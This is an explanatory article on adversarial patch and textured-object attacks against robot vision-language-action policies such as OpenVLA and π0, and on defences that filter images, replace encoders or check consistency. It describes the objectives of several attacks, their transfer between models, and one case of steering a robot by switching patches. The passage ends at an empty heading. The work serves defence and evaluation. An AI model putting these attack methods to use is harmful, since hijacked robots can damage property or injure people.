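# Protecting robot perception from adversarial attacks: defences that work with any policy, and their limits

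## How a robot turns images into actions, and where defences can be placed

Robots increasingly choose their movements with neural networks that take camera images as input. As with image classifiers, an attacker can compute a pattern that makes such a network err whenever the pattern appears in the image. The robot then moves incorrectly. For example, a printed patch on the table, a textured object or a beam of light can make an arm miss the cup it should lift. The part of the robot's software that turns observations and an instruction into actions is called the policy. A perception defence processes the image, changes the network that encodes it, or checks what the robot sees, and leaves the rest of the policy unchanged. If such a defence works, engineers can in principle add it to many robots without retraining each one.

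### One control step

Much of the recent research concerns vision-language-action models (VLAs). A vision-language model gives text answers to questions about pictures, and developers turn it into a VLA by training it further on recordings of robots until it outputs movements. Researchers often test OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion parameters. *OpenVLA* (2024), the paper that introduced it, describes its control loop in detail.

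At each step, the model receives a written instruction and one colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. It keeps no earlier frames (*What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, 2025), so it cannot use an earlier clean image to correct a corrupted one. A visual encoder divides the image into a 16-by-16 grid and turns each of the 256 squares into a vector called an embedding. (The literature also calls these squares patches, but they are unrelated to adversarial patches.) OpenVLA's encoder consists of two networks side by side: SigLIP, which learned to match pictures with text, and DINOv2, which adds finer spatial detail. A small projector network then converts the embeddings into the format that the language model uses for words.

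The instruction becomes a second list of vectors, one for each word or piece of a word. The backbone, the language model Llama 2, processes both lists together and outputs seven tokens: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its orientation and one for opening or closing it. Each token stands for one of 256 bins, which divide the range of movements in the training data, excluding the most extreme 1% at either end. The controller turns the bins into a small movement, the arm moves, and the camera takes a new image. On a consumer graphics card, the model produces about six actions a second.

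In *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) write the action *A* as a function of the image *v* and the instruction *t*, *A* = *f*(*E*ᵥ(*v*), *E*ₜ(*t*)), where *E*ᵥ is the visual encoder with its projector, *E*ₜ is the language encoder and *f* is the backbone. The backbone receives the image only as the embeddings *E*ᵥ(*v*), so an attacker who can push those embeddings far from their normal values does not need to know anything about *f*.

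A small pattern can do this because its effect spreads. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels covers about 5% of the image, but each embedding takes in information from the others through an operation called attention, so the patch also affects the embeddings of clean squares. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (Pang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) traced this effect through OpenVLA by comparing the same frame with and without a patch. The embeddings of the two versions became more similar in the first layer of the language model, where the many clean squares diluted the patch, and then diverged in the deeper layers.

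Other VLAs share this overall design but use different components. *OpenEAI-Platform* (2026) lists backbones from 500 million to 7 billion parameters, most of them between 2 and 4 billion. Some models, such as OpenVLA, output discrete tokens. Others, such as Physical Intelligence's π0 and π0.5, start from random numbers and refine them into a movement over several passes, a method called flow matching. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kim, Finn and Liang, 2025) rebuilt OpenVLA as OpenVLA-OFT, which can also take a wrist camera and the robot's own joint measurements (proprioception) as inputs. In simulated tests, OpenVLA-OFT predicted eight movements at a time and carried out all eight before taking the next image. This made the robot faster and more successful, but it also means that one bad image affects all eight movements.

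### Robots with a separate object detector

Older robots divide the work among separate programs. An object detector puts a box around the cup, a second network may trace its outline, and a planner computes a path to it. Engineers still build such pipelines. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) describes one that combines the detector Grounding DINO with the segmentation model SAM. Attacks on these pipelines predate VLAs by years. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists a 2017 attack on the iCub humanoid's object classifier and many later attacks on detectors and trackers.

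In a pipeline with a separate detector and planner, an adversarial attack changes the robot's actions by changing the detector's output. The detector may label a cup as a bowl or miss it entirely, so even a planner that works correctly plans for the wrong scene. Engineers can easily inspect the labels by logging them or comparing them with a second detector's output. A vision-language-action model (VLA) has no such list of objects between camera and action, only a few hundred vectors that no person can read. This gives the attacker more ways to succeed, because any sufficiently large change to the vectors may be enough, and it leaves the defender with no obvious intermediate output to check.

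### Why errors accumulate

In either design, each action changes what the camera sees next. Errors can therefore grow over a rollout, which is a complete attempt at a task, from the first image to success or failure. VLAs learn mainly by imitating demonstrations. According to *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026), a small error moves the robot into a position that the demonstrations rarely contain, and the policy then makes further errors because it has to act on unfamiliar images. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) dates this problem to 1988. When actions are continuous, as a robot's are, the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task even if the physical system is stable, according to *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025). Executing actions in chunks reduces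 the number of decisions, so errors have fewer chances to compound, which partly offsets the drawback of acting on old images.

Errors do not always grow. *CREATE* (2026) injected random hardware faults into robots that had a high-level planner and a low-level controller. The planner's success rate collapsed at about two bit errors in 100 million, whereas the controller tolerated up to about one in 10,000. *CREATE* attributes this to how often the system calls the controller, since a fault spoils one step and the next decision corrects it. A patch taped to the table does not allow this recovery, because it is still there in the next image.

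In *BadWAM*, Li, Yang and Wang (2026) mounted a sustained attack on simulated robots whose policies predict how the scene will develop as well as choosing actions. Small changes to the camera images shifted the robots' actions, and these shifts persisted from one decision to the next and added up. Failed rollouts had accumulated much larger shifts than successful ones. In the rollout they illustrate, the arm starts plausibly, then drifts, knocks over nearby objects and fails to grasp the second item.

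A test on single stored images can show how far an attack moves one output, but not whether the robot recovers. *OpenVLA* reports that compressing its model to 8-bit numbers left accuracy on stored images about the same but cut the success rate on a real arm from 71.3% to 58.1%. The cause was delay, as the compressed model produced only 1.2 actions a second on the graphics card used, in a set-up designed for five. When the robot finished each action before computing the next, the 8-bit version scored 74.4%, against 70.0% for the uncompressed one. A defence that slows the control loop could lower the success rate in the same way, even with no attacker present.

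### LIBERO and the success rate

Most studies of these defences therefore run full rollouts, usually in simulation on a benchmark called LIBERO. Liu, Zhu and colleagues built it to study how robots carry knowledge from one task to the next (*LIBERO*, 2023). VLA researchers adopted four of its task suites, each with ten tasks and 50 human demonstrations per task. The simulator checks logical conditions, such as whether the bowl is on the plate, and ends the rollout once all of them hold. The success rate is the share of rollouts that reach this point. It does not measure side effects, so a rollout in which the arm knocks over a bottle can still count as a success.

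The usual protocol runs each task 50 times, or 500 rollouts per suite. At a success rate near 50%, this gives a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so small differences between defences could be due to chance. Baselines differ by more than that between papers. The table gives the success rate of OpenVLA with no attack, after fine-tuning on each suite, as three papers measured it.

| Suite | What varies between the tasks | *OpenVLA* | Xu and colleagues | Pang and colleagues |
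|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Which of two identical bowls to move, given its location | 84.7% | 85.9% | 79.4% |
| Object | The object to pick up and place | 88.4% | 88.0% | 68.8% |
| Goal | The task, with the same objects in the same layout | 79.2% | 73.1% | 77.4% |
| Long | Longer tasks with varied objects and layouts | 53.7% | 51.9% | 49.4% |
| Average | | 76.5% | 74.7% | 68.8% |

The measurements on the Object suite differ by almost 20 points, even though the model and tasks are nominally the same, so comparisons within one paper are much more reliable than comparisons between papers.

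OpenVLA's success rate also drops considerably with patterns that nobody optimized. In tests by Pang and colleagues, a square of random noise lowered its average from 68.8% to 49.0%, and a plain grey square had about the same effect. The newer π0.5 fell only from 96.6% to 94.6% with noise. Without a meaningless patch as a control, an evaluation will overstate the attack's effect by including damage that any stray sticker would cause, and a defence that has only made the robot less sensitive to clutter may appear to stop the attack.

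### What the attacker wants and what the attacker has

Untargeted attacks aim to cause any failure, while targeted attacks aim for a particular outcome, such as a chosen trajectory or an arm that freezes. *TRAP* (2026), for example, uses a patch to steer a VLA's intermediate reasoning towards actions the attacker has chosen. Targeted attacks are harder to build, and a defence that reduces them to random failure is useful even though the task success rate may not show it.

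The attacker's access matters at least as much. An attacker with all the policy's parameters can calculate how each pixel of the patch affects the final action and adjust the patch accordingly. The first systematic attacks on VLAs assumed this level of access. Xu and colleagues need only the encoders' parameters, because they design their patch to distort the embeddings and don't take the backbone into account.

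Pang and colleagues assume an attacker with even less access. The attacker cannot use the robot's policy or any other VLA, only the public vision-language model that the developers started from. For OpenVLA, that parent model is Prismatic-7B. A patch optimized on Prismatic cut OpenVLA's average success rate to about 33%, some 16 points lower than random noise did. The same method had almost no effect on π0.5, which scored 93.6% with the patch and 94.6% with noise. Pang and colleagues attribute this to π0.5's heavier retraining, which moved it further from its parent, and to its flow-matching output, which smooths out disturbances. They tested only one such model, so it is hard to tell how much each factor contributes.

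*When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) assumes an attacker between these cases, who has a VLA related to the target and hopes that a patch designed on it will transfer. This is realistic because many companies fine-tune the same public checkpoints, but the patch may transfer poorly. In *TRAP*, the attack succeeded in 48% of cases on the version of the model used to design it and in 18% on a sibling. An attacker without any parameters can instead query the policy. Li and colleagues did this in *BadWAM*, using 17 queries per decision to cut one policy's success rate on LIBERO from 96.5% to 43.1%. However, their attacker intercepts the digital camera feed and slightly alters every pixel, which an attacker limited to printed patches cannot do.

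The weakest attacker has access only to the scene. *EnvTrap* (Liu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) limits the attacker to rearranging objects that are already there, for instance by resting something heavy on the item that the robot will remove. Five policies took the hazardous action in 83.4% of cases on average. The image in these tests shows the scene accurately, so a defence that looks for manipulated pixels cannot detect the attack.

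### Three places for a perception defence

The image is the earliest point where a defence can intervene. A program between the camera and the policy can look for a suspicious region and paint over it, or otherwise alter the image to weaken the attack, which researchers call purification. The program needs access to the camera stream but not to the policy's parameters.

A second option is to replace the visual encoder. Xu and colleagues retrain it so that a patched image yields nearly the same embeddings as the clean one. The new encoder also imitates the old one on clean images, so the original backbone can stay unchanged. This requires access to the encoder's parameters, which differ from policy to policy. OpenVLA's developers found that they had to train the encoder along with the rest of the model to get good performance. In one comparison, the success rate was 80.0% when they trained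 the encoder and 46.7% when they left it frozen.

The remaining option is a consistency check, which compares what the image implies with other evidence, such as the joint sensors, a second camera or an independent object detector. Pang and colleagues propose using an object detector this way but do not test it. A check only raises an alarm, so somebody still has to decide what the robot does next. It also depends on evidence that the attacker has not corrupted too. The policies in *BadWAM* predict future images, but these predictions are poor evidence for a check because they come from the same corrupted input. They also shifted by similar amounts in many failed and successful rollouts.

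The main alternative is to retrain the whole policy on attacked images. Computing time is a weaker objection to this than it first appears. Training OpenVLA from its parent model took 64 data-centre processors 14 days, but adapting the finished model to a new task takes 10 to 15 hours on one processor, with a method that trains only 1.4% as many parameters. However, the work must be repeated for every new policy. *Robustness as a Transferable Skill* (2026) addresses this problem by examining whether robustness learned on some tasks can protect a policy for another task, without adversarially training that policy.

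Safety filters check the robot's actions. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) discusses control barrier functions, which are mathematical limits that keep a robot's commands within a safe set, and other safeguards that block dangerous commands as they arise. The gate that Liu and colleagues built for *EnvTrap* is a learned filter, in which a vision-language model predicts the consequence of a proposed action and blocks the action if the prediction is bad. In simulation, it lowered the rate of triggered hazards by 76 percentage points on average. Filters can thus stop harm that cleaning the image would not prevent. They do little when a patch makes a robot put the wrong bowl on the plate, because every movement may be safe.

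## What it takes for a defence to work with any policy

A team that runs several kinds of robot would save a lot of work if one perception defence fitted all of them. Researchers describe such defences as model-agnostic, as plug-ins or as suitable for an arbitrary VLA. These words cover four separate claims:

- The defence leaves the policy's parameters unchanged.
- It needs no access to the policy's internals, such as its embeddings or attention.
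- It needs no retraining for each new model.
- It needs no knowledge of the attack.

### Why one claim does not imply the others

A policy is frozen if adding a defence does not change its parameters, but the defence may still need access to the policy's internals. *RECLAIM* (2026) uses the policy's own attention and action responses to guide its changes to the image, so it cannot protect a policy that returns only finished actions. *Detect and Suppress* (2026) needs deeper access. It uses a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to detect attacks, and then suppresses an internal feature associated with patches. Such features differ between models, so engineers would have to find them again for each one. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) records the access that each defence requires as a separate property.

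Some defences need to query the policy but not to read its parameters. In *Run-time Observation Interventions Make Vision-Language-Action Models More Visually Robust*, Hancock, Ren and Majumdar (2024) present BYOVLA ("bring your own VLA"), which works with any vision-language-action model (VLA). It edits image regions that are irrelevant to the task but affect the policy's output. To find them, it has to run the policy several times, which a robot's computer may be too slow to do between two actions.

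*Robustness as a Transferable Skill* avoids retraining but changes the policy. It subtracts the parameters of an ordinary encoder from those of a hardened one and adds the difference to the encoder of a policy trained for other tasks. This requires access to the second policy's parameters, and the two encoders must share an architecture and starting point. The protection is also limited by the original training. With a difference learned from one patch attack, OpenVLA's success rate on LIBERO's Goal suite rose from zero to 59.2% under that attack, but only to 2.0% under another that targets the model's attention.

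A defence that makes few assumptions about the attack may need more information about the policy. *CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) covers every attack below a size limit, including attacks by someone who knows the defence. However, it first measures how much the policy's actions vary when parts of clean images are masked, and that variation differs between policies. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) likewise sets up its check with 1,000 frames from the training demonstrations of each LIBERO suite. Neither defence retrains the policy, but both need this setup again for a new robot.

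Xu and colleagues use "model-agnostic" in their title. They ran their attack on OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT and π0, each time with access to the encoder's parameters, but tested their defence only on OpenVLA. Other teams could repeat the defence's training procedure on any policy with a separate visual encoder, but each resulting encoder would fit only the policy it was trained for.

### Two designs that allow reuse

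An image-to-image filter takes a camera image and returns another of the same size and format. With a filter *g*, the policy computes *f*(*E*ᵥ(*g*(*v*)), *E*ₜ(*t*)) instead of *f*(*E*ᵥ(*v*), *E*ₜ(*t*)), and no other part of the system has to change. For example, the restoration network in *Improving Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Models by Restoring Corrupted Visual Inputs* (2026) sits directly in front of the VLA and estimates the clean image from every raw frame. It works at 360 by 360 pixels for LIBERO and 480 by 480 for another simulator, Meta-World.

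Besides having the right format, a defence's output must preserve the information the policy needs. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) examines this problem in software agents that read screenshots and photographs. Existing purifiers assume that the image has a fixed resolution, that the evidence is spread across the whole image, and that the attack is a small perturbation. These assumptions suit image classifiers but fail for the agents. Robots may have a similar problem. A classifier can recognize a kitchen from almost any part of the picture, while a robot closing its gripper on a cup depends on the few pixels that show the cup's edge. A filter that smooths those pixels could pass an image classification test and still make the robot miss the cup.

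The other design replaces the encoder with one whose output stays close to the original embeddings, as Xu and colleagues did. *LCLA* (2026) applies the same principle to agents that navigate by written instructions. It trains a visual adapter to reproduce the internal vectors of an expert controller and keeps the controller's action head (the network that outputs the movement) fixed. Developers can then update the visual part without retraining the controller, as long as its vectors still match the expert's.

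A filter can in principle work with any policy that accepts the same images, but a replacement encoder can work only with policies that take the same embeddings as input. For example, OpenVLA's backbone could not use embeddings made for π0.

### Why small embedding errors should mean small action errors

The case for matching embeddings rests on a property called Lipschitz continuity. Let *h* be the part of the policy that turns embeddings into an action, with the instruction held fixed. It is *L*-Lipschitz if, for any two sets of embeddings *z*₁ and *z*₂,

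‖*h*(*z*₁) − *h*(*z*₂)‖ ≤ *L* ‖*z*₁ − *z*₂‖.

The bars denote the length of a vector, so the output never changes by more than *L* times the change in the input. Let *z*₁ be the original encoder's embeddings of the clean image and *z*₂ the new encoder's embeddings of the patched one. If *L* = 5 and the two differ by 0.02, the action differs from the normal one by at most 5 × 0.02 = 0.1. The bound holds for every patch where the embedding error is at most 0.02, however the attacker made it.

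Whether an action error of 0.1 is harmless depends on the policy. *RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that noise of 0.05, or 2.5% of an action's range, cut π0's success rate to 52.4%, and noise of 0.1 made it fail completely. *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (Trinh, Akhtar and Azam, 2026) reports that three other policies were more tolerant. They still completed 76% to 87% of rollouts when random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 was added to every action component except the gripper, but none completed more than 9% when the standard deviation was 0.5.

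The 0.02 must also be the combined error of all the embeddings. OpenVLA has 256. If each is off by 0.02, the combined error is 0.02 × √256 = 0.32, and the same *L* allows an action error of up to 1.6.

### Where the argument breaks down

In practice *L* is unknown, but multiplying together the most that each layer can stretch a vector gives an upper bound. Trinh and colleagues did this for OpenVLA-OFT's action head and obtained about 856. At that value, an embedding error of 0.02 allows an action error of about 17, several times a robot's whole range of movement. The true figure for the head may be much lower, since a single input is unlikely to be stretched by the maximum amount at every layer. But the calculation leaves out the language backbone, which processes the embeddings before the head receives them.

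Attention makes the backbone harder to bound. *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026) notes that standard attention has no finite *L* that holds for all inputs. An image encoder does have a finite *L* because its pixel values are bounded, but that *L* may be very large, and ordinary training does not control it. Engineers can limit it by restricting how far each layer stretches its input and by using a different form of attention. Doing this to the backbone would mean changing and retraining the policy, which the defence was supposed to leave unchanged.

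The same kind of calculation gives a small value, at most 0.77, for the action head in *LCLA*, and the agent still succeeded in 88% of trials when random noise of standard deviation 2.0 disturbed its internal vectors. But a small value for the last stage does not protect the policy if earlier stages amplify the error. Trinh and colleagues also tested RD-VLA, a policy that refines its internal state twelve times before acting. Its final layer shrinks every input to less than a tenth of its length, but a deliberate attack that could alter each pixel by about 3% still reduced its success rate from 89.2% to zero.

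A policy's success under random noise is a poor predictor of its success under attack. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 89.0% of rollouts with strong random noise in its images, but in only 18.2% under the 3% attack, even though the attack changed each pixel by at most about a sixth of the typical change in the noise test.

Policies that output discrete tokens need separate treatment. OpenVLA, for example, chooses the highest-scoring of 256 bins for each action component. Most small errors do not change which bin is chosen, so they do not affect the action. But when two bins are nearly tied for the highest score, an arbitrarily small error can switch the choice, so no finite *L* applies. Trinh and colleagues give the final stage of DeepThinkVLA, a policy with 2,048 bins, an *L* of 0.001, based on the distance between neighbouring bins. This figure assumes that the choice moves by only one bin, but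 the bin with the second-highest score may be far away. A single switch in the gripper component can make the robot let go of the object.

Training adds another gap because it lowers the average embedding error, while the bound depends on the largest error. An attacker looks for images and patches that produce large errors. Suppose the error is 0.01 on 99 images and 1.01 on one. The average is 0.02, as in the example above, but with *L* = 5 the action on that one image can be wrong by about 5.

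Finally, the bound covers only one step, while errors accumulate over a rollout. Fifty errors of 0.1 in the same direction can add up to 5. *Vision-Predictor-Action* also points out that a tiny movement can change the image abruptly when one object hides or touches another. *Beyond Patch Removal* (2026) tested defences that started late, with the patch still visible. When the defence started after one chunk of actions, adapters trained on attacked images rescued 41.0% to 48.7% of rollouts on LIBERO's Long suite, against 7.7% with no defence. Starting after five chunks substantially reduced recovery for all of these adapters. Each run had only 26 rollouts, but the drop suggests that correct perception cannot always undo earlier mistakes.

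The Lipschitz argument is therefore a good reason to train an encoder to match the old embeddings, but only rollouts can show whether the match is close enough.

### Shared encoders help both sides

Few developers train a visual encoder from scratch. Most start from DINOv2, or from SigLIP or CLIP, which both learned from pictures and text. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, report that developers typically freeze the encoder during robot training or adjust it only lightly. Where that holds, policies that share an encoder receive nearly the same embeddings even if their backbones and robot arms differ, so a hardened version of the encoder could replace the original in all of them. OpenVLA is an exception because its developers trained the encoder along with the rest of the model.

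Attacks can carry over between policies for the same reason defences can, which is that many policies share pretrained components. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI*, by Li and colleagues, warns that weaknesses in CLIP and SigLIP pass to every system built on them. Pang and colleagues demonstrated this on UniVLA, which, like OpenVLA, is built on Prismatic-7B. Patches made on Prismatic-7B cut UniVLA's average success rate from 93.1% to 46.0%, compared with 67.6% for random noise. Patches made from an unrelated set of real-world robot images worked about as well, so the attacker did not need pictures of the robot's tasks.

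Pang and colleagues also made patches on two models that are less closely related to OpenVLA:

| Model used to make the patch | Its visual encoder | Its language model | OpenVLA's average success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prismatic-7B | SigLIP and DINOv2, as in OpenVLA | Llama 2, as in OpenVLA | 33.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | CLIP | Llama 2, as in OpenVLA | 43.8% |
| PaliGemma-3B | Based on SigLIP alone | Different | 48.7% |
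| None (random noise) | | | 49.0% |

Sharing only the language model gave the attacker about 5 points beyond random noise, and sharing both the language model and the encoder gave about 16. This suggests that the encoder matters more, although no model in the comparison shared only the full encoder. PaliGemma's result shows that sharing SigLIP is not enough. The heavy retraining that may have helped π0.5 resist such patches would probably also make a defence built for its parent model fit badly, because the backbone has adapted to different embeddings.

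Pang and colleagues suggest organizing defences around the parent model, with one shared collection of patches for testing and training all its descendants, but they did not try this. Many robots would benefit from the same work, but an attacker who found a way past the shared defence could use it against all of them.

### Hardening the whole policy instead

Policy-level methods avoid the step from embeddings to actions by training on the actions. In *RobustVLA*, Guo and colleagues fine-tune a policy to give the right action despite altered images and instructions, and to tolerate the worst small errors in its own output. At each training step, an algorithm picks the type of input disturbance that currently does the most harm. π0's average success rate rose from 62.6% to 76.6% across 17 types of disturbance, including motor noise and reworded instructions, which no image filter can correct.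 BYOVLA raised the average under visual corruptions by 4 points but did not raise it under the other types.

*STRONG-VLA* (Xie, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy in two stages. It first learns from increasingly severe disturbances, in the text and then in the images, then trains on clean data to recover its precision. Both groups report gains on more than one VLA, after training each model separately.

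Another advantage of training on actions is that it penalizes an embedding error only if the error changes what the robot does, whereas embedding matching penalizes harmless and harmful errors alike. But it needs recorded actions as well as images, and access to the whole policy. The reported gains are also mainly against noise, occlusion, shifted cameras and similar faults. None of the 17 disturbances in *RobustVLA* is a patch optimized against the policy, so its results do not show how well a policy trained this way would withstand one.

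## Attacks with printed patches and textured objects

An adversarial patch may use any colours, but it covers only a limited part of the image. When a pattern *δ* is pasted into an image *v*, the policy receives

*v*′ = (1 − *m*) ⊙ *v* + *m* ⊙ *δ*.

The mask *m* is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies two images pixel by pixel. The pattern therefore replaces the camera's pixels inside the patch and leaves the rest unchanged.

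The attacker does not know exactly which images the robot will see, so one pattern has to work on all of them. An optimizer looks for the pattern that maximizes an attack objective *J*, averaged over many recorded images and placements:

*δ*\* = arg max 𝔼[*J*(*v*′)].

At each step, the optimisation adjusts the pattern in the direction that helps on average across images and positions, so changes that help in only one image or position tend to cancel out. In *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) also randomly sheared and rotated the images so that the patch would work from different viewing angles.

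The formula describes pasting a pattern digitally onto the image, which only approximates a printed sheet. When the arm passes in front of a real sheet, it hides part of the pattern, whereas a pasted pattern always stays on top. Printing and room lighting also change the colours.

### Objectives that target the actions

The attacks differ mainly in what they choose as *J*. Wang and colleagues started from the way OpenVLA picks one of 256 bins for each action component. An ordinary attack on a classifier counts any wrong class as a success. Neighbouring bins differ by only about 0.007, however, so a robot that picks the next bin still moves almost normally. They designed three objectives that take the size or direction of the movement into account:

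- **UADA** (untargeted action discrepancy attack) pushes each chosen component towards the end of its range that is farthest from the correct value. Picking a bin is an all-or-nothing choice, which gives the optimizer nothing to follow, so UADA works with the average of all bins weighted by their probabilities.
- **UPA** (untargeted position-aware attack) uses only the three components that move the gripper through space. It makes the movement differ from the correct one in direction and length.
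- **TMA** (targeted manipulation attack) pushes some or all components towards values that the attacker has chosen.

UADA, TMA and UPA all need the parameters of the whole policy. *When Robots Obey the Patch* compared them on OpenVLA with the ordinary objective, which rewards any wrong class. OpenVLA completed 76.5% of LIBERO rollouts without a patch and 71.7% with random noise. It completed at most 0.2% under UADA, 6.9% under TMA and 10.3% under UPA. The ordinary objective reduced completion to at most 0.5%, so the reasoning about neighbouring bins made little difference here.

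TMA can hold an action component at a chosen value, but it does not let the attacker guide the robot to a chosen place. In *Test-time Adversarial Takeover* (Yin, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a person did this with other kinds of robot policy by switching between patches. The attacker needed full access to the policy and inserted patches covering 25% of the image into the camera feed.

### EDPA: attacking the encoder alone

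The embedding disruption patch attack (EDPA) by Xu and colleagues ignores the actions and needs only the encoders' parameters. One part of its objective compares the embeddings of the clean and the patched image. It rewards patterns that make the patched embedding of a square less like the clean embedding of the same square, relative to the patched embeddings of other squares. The other part measures how far the patch changes the match between image and instruction. If *e*ᵢ and *e*′ᵢ are the clean and patched embeddings of square *i*, and *w*ⱼ is the embedding of word *j*, this part is the average over all squares and words of

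|cos(*e*ᵢ, *w*ⱼ) − cos(*e*′ᵢ, *w*ⱼ)|,

where the cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction.

Xu and colleagues tested the attack on LIBERO with 50×50-pixel patches in 224×224-pixel images, using three random seeds. The table gives success rates averaged over the four suites. In the last column, the attacker had access only to the base model from which the tested policy was fine-tuned.

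| Policy | No patch | Random noise | EDPA patch made on the policy itself | EDPA patch made on its base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 74.7% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 25.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.2% | 85.7% | 35.2% | 70.3% |
| π0 | 85.4% | 80.6% | 53.9% | 76.1% |

OpenVLA lost all of its 74.7 points, but it lost 21 with noise alone. OpenVLA-OFT lost about 62 points and π0 about 31. Both also use a wrist camera, and Xu and colleagues suggest that the additional view may help. This comparison is not enough to confirm that, because the policies also differ in their training and in how they output actions. The two-camera tests also differed from an attack with one printed sheet, because Xu and colleagues pasted a separate pattern into each view. They could not work out how a single patch would look from both cameras at once.

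The attention maps suggest how the patch takes effect. In OpenVLA, the words of the instruction normally attend to the arm and the relevant objects, and a noise patch hardly changed this. With an EDPA patch in the corner of the image, the words attended mostly to the patch in both the first and last layers.

### Patches that transfer between policies

UPA-RFAS, the attack in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, is designed for an attacker who has OpenVLA but wants to stop a different policy. Like EDPA, it moves the embeddings of the patched image away from those of the clean image. This is expected to transfer because a linear map from one policy's visual features explained about 65% of the variation in another's. UPA-RFAS also adds faint noise to each training image to counteract the patch, so the patch has to rely on features that are hard to cancel. Two more loss terms increase the attention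 from the instruction's words to the patch and make the patch's embeddings resemble those of common command words such as "put" or "left".

On a version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on all four LIBERO suites, the UPA-RFAS patch cut the success rate from 98.3% to 5.8%, while the best earlier objective cut it to 41.3%. UPA-RFAS was weaker against four versions each trained on a single suite, where the success rate was 43.5%. That rate was 61.5% when the attacker made the patch from real-world footage instead of simulated images.

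The noise, the attention term and the command-word term seem to contribute little to the attack. Removing any one of them raised the robot's success rate by only 1 or 2 points, which could be chance with 400 rollouts per variant. Removing the part of the objective that moves the embeddings raised it from 61.5% to 85.8%. Patch size also had a large effect. With patches covering 3%, 5%, 7% and 10% of the image, the success rate was 79.8%, 61.5%, 39.0% and 20.8%.

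*VLA-Hijack* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) instead attacks how the policy perceives its own robot. One part of the attack's objective changes the image embeddings, mainly in the regions the encoder attends to most, which usually include the arm. The other part makes the encoder represent the patch as an arm, by matching the patch's embeddings to words such as "robot" and "claw" and to the average embedding of the real arm. If the attack works, the policy loses track of the real arm and treats the patch as the arm.

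Fu and colleagues used OpenVLA and real-world footage to make patches, then tested them in simulation on twelve policies, four versions each of OpenVLA, UniVLA and CronusVLA. CronusVLA uses several frames and outputs continuous actions. The table gives the average success rate for each family.

| Policy family | No patch | Random noise | Plain picture of an arm | TMA, the best earlier attack here | VLA-Hijack |
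|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 74.5% | 68.2% | 50.0% | 59.6% | 0.3% |
| UniVLA | 95.0% | 93.2% | 89.7% | 89.6% | 26.5% |
| CronusVLA | 91.8% | 90.5% | 90.0% | 87.8% | 82.2% |

VLA-Hijack transferred much better than the earlier attacks, but mostly to UniVLA. Fu and colleagues attribute the transfer to every policy's need to locate the robot's own arm. OpenVLA and UniVLA also share a parent model, which could explain part of the result.

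The earlier attacks may also have been stronger than these figures suggest. Fu and colleagues made UADA patches on OpenVLA from real-world footage, aimed at the three position components, and report that these left OpenVLA's LIBERO versions with a success rate of 64.2%. *When Robots Obey the Patch* reports 0.0% for nominally the same test. The two groups may have trained the patches for different lengths of time or placed them differently. How much a new attack appears to improve on earlier ones depends a lot on how well its authors reproduced them.

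### Limited transfer to π0

π0 has a different backbone, different training data and a different way of producing actions, and patches made on OpenVLA have little effect on it. UPA-RFAS lowered its success rate from 92.0% to 86.0%, or to 83.5% with real-world footage. The best earlier objective left 88.5% in the simulated setting, so the advantage of 2.5 points could be chance. Even a patch made on π0's own base model did little in the tests by Xu and colleagues, leaving a success rate only 4.5 points below that with random noise.

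π0 is less resistant when the attacker makes the patch for it specifically. In *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, a VLA-Hijack patch optimized on the Spatial suite cut its average from 92% to 21% across all four suites. EDPA left 82% in the same tests, far more than the 54% that Xu and colleagues had measured. π0's good results against patches borrowed from OpenVLA thus say little about how it would fare against an attacker who downloads π0 itself.

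### Textured objects

A flat patch looks distorted from the side and cannot be seen from behind. An attacker can avoid this by putting the pattern on a three-dimensional object. Tex3D, a 2026 attack, optimizes the surface texture of objects to disrupt the robot from varying viewpoints.

In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) placed a textured sphere with a radius of 3 cm at random in the workspace. They had no access to the policies' parameters, so they ran the simulated robot with slightly different textures and compared the outcomes to estimate which changes strengthened the attack. Their objective rewards failed tasks, paths that stray from the normal one and abrupt changes of direction. It gives more weight to errors late in the rollout, when the robot needs the most precision.

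The tests covered 13 tasks for a two-armed robot with three cameras, at least two of which could see the sphere. The sphere reduced the average success rates of π0 and another policy, RDT, by 31.2% to 39.9%. In scenes with random lighting, materials and clutter, π0 succeeded in 1.9% of rollouts and RDT in 2.1%. Success also fell considerably when only one camera could see the sphere, so adding a camera does not guarantee protection.

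Yang and colleagues optimized the texture on the same two policies they attacked, so their results are consistent with π0's resistance to transferred patches. The optimization took about a week on one data-centre processor and needed a simulator to run the policy repeatedly. An attacker who can only watch the robot could not carry it out.

### Seeing only the start of a rollout

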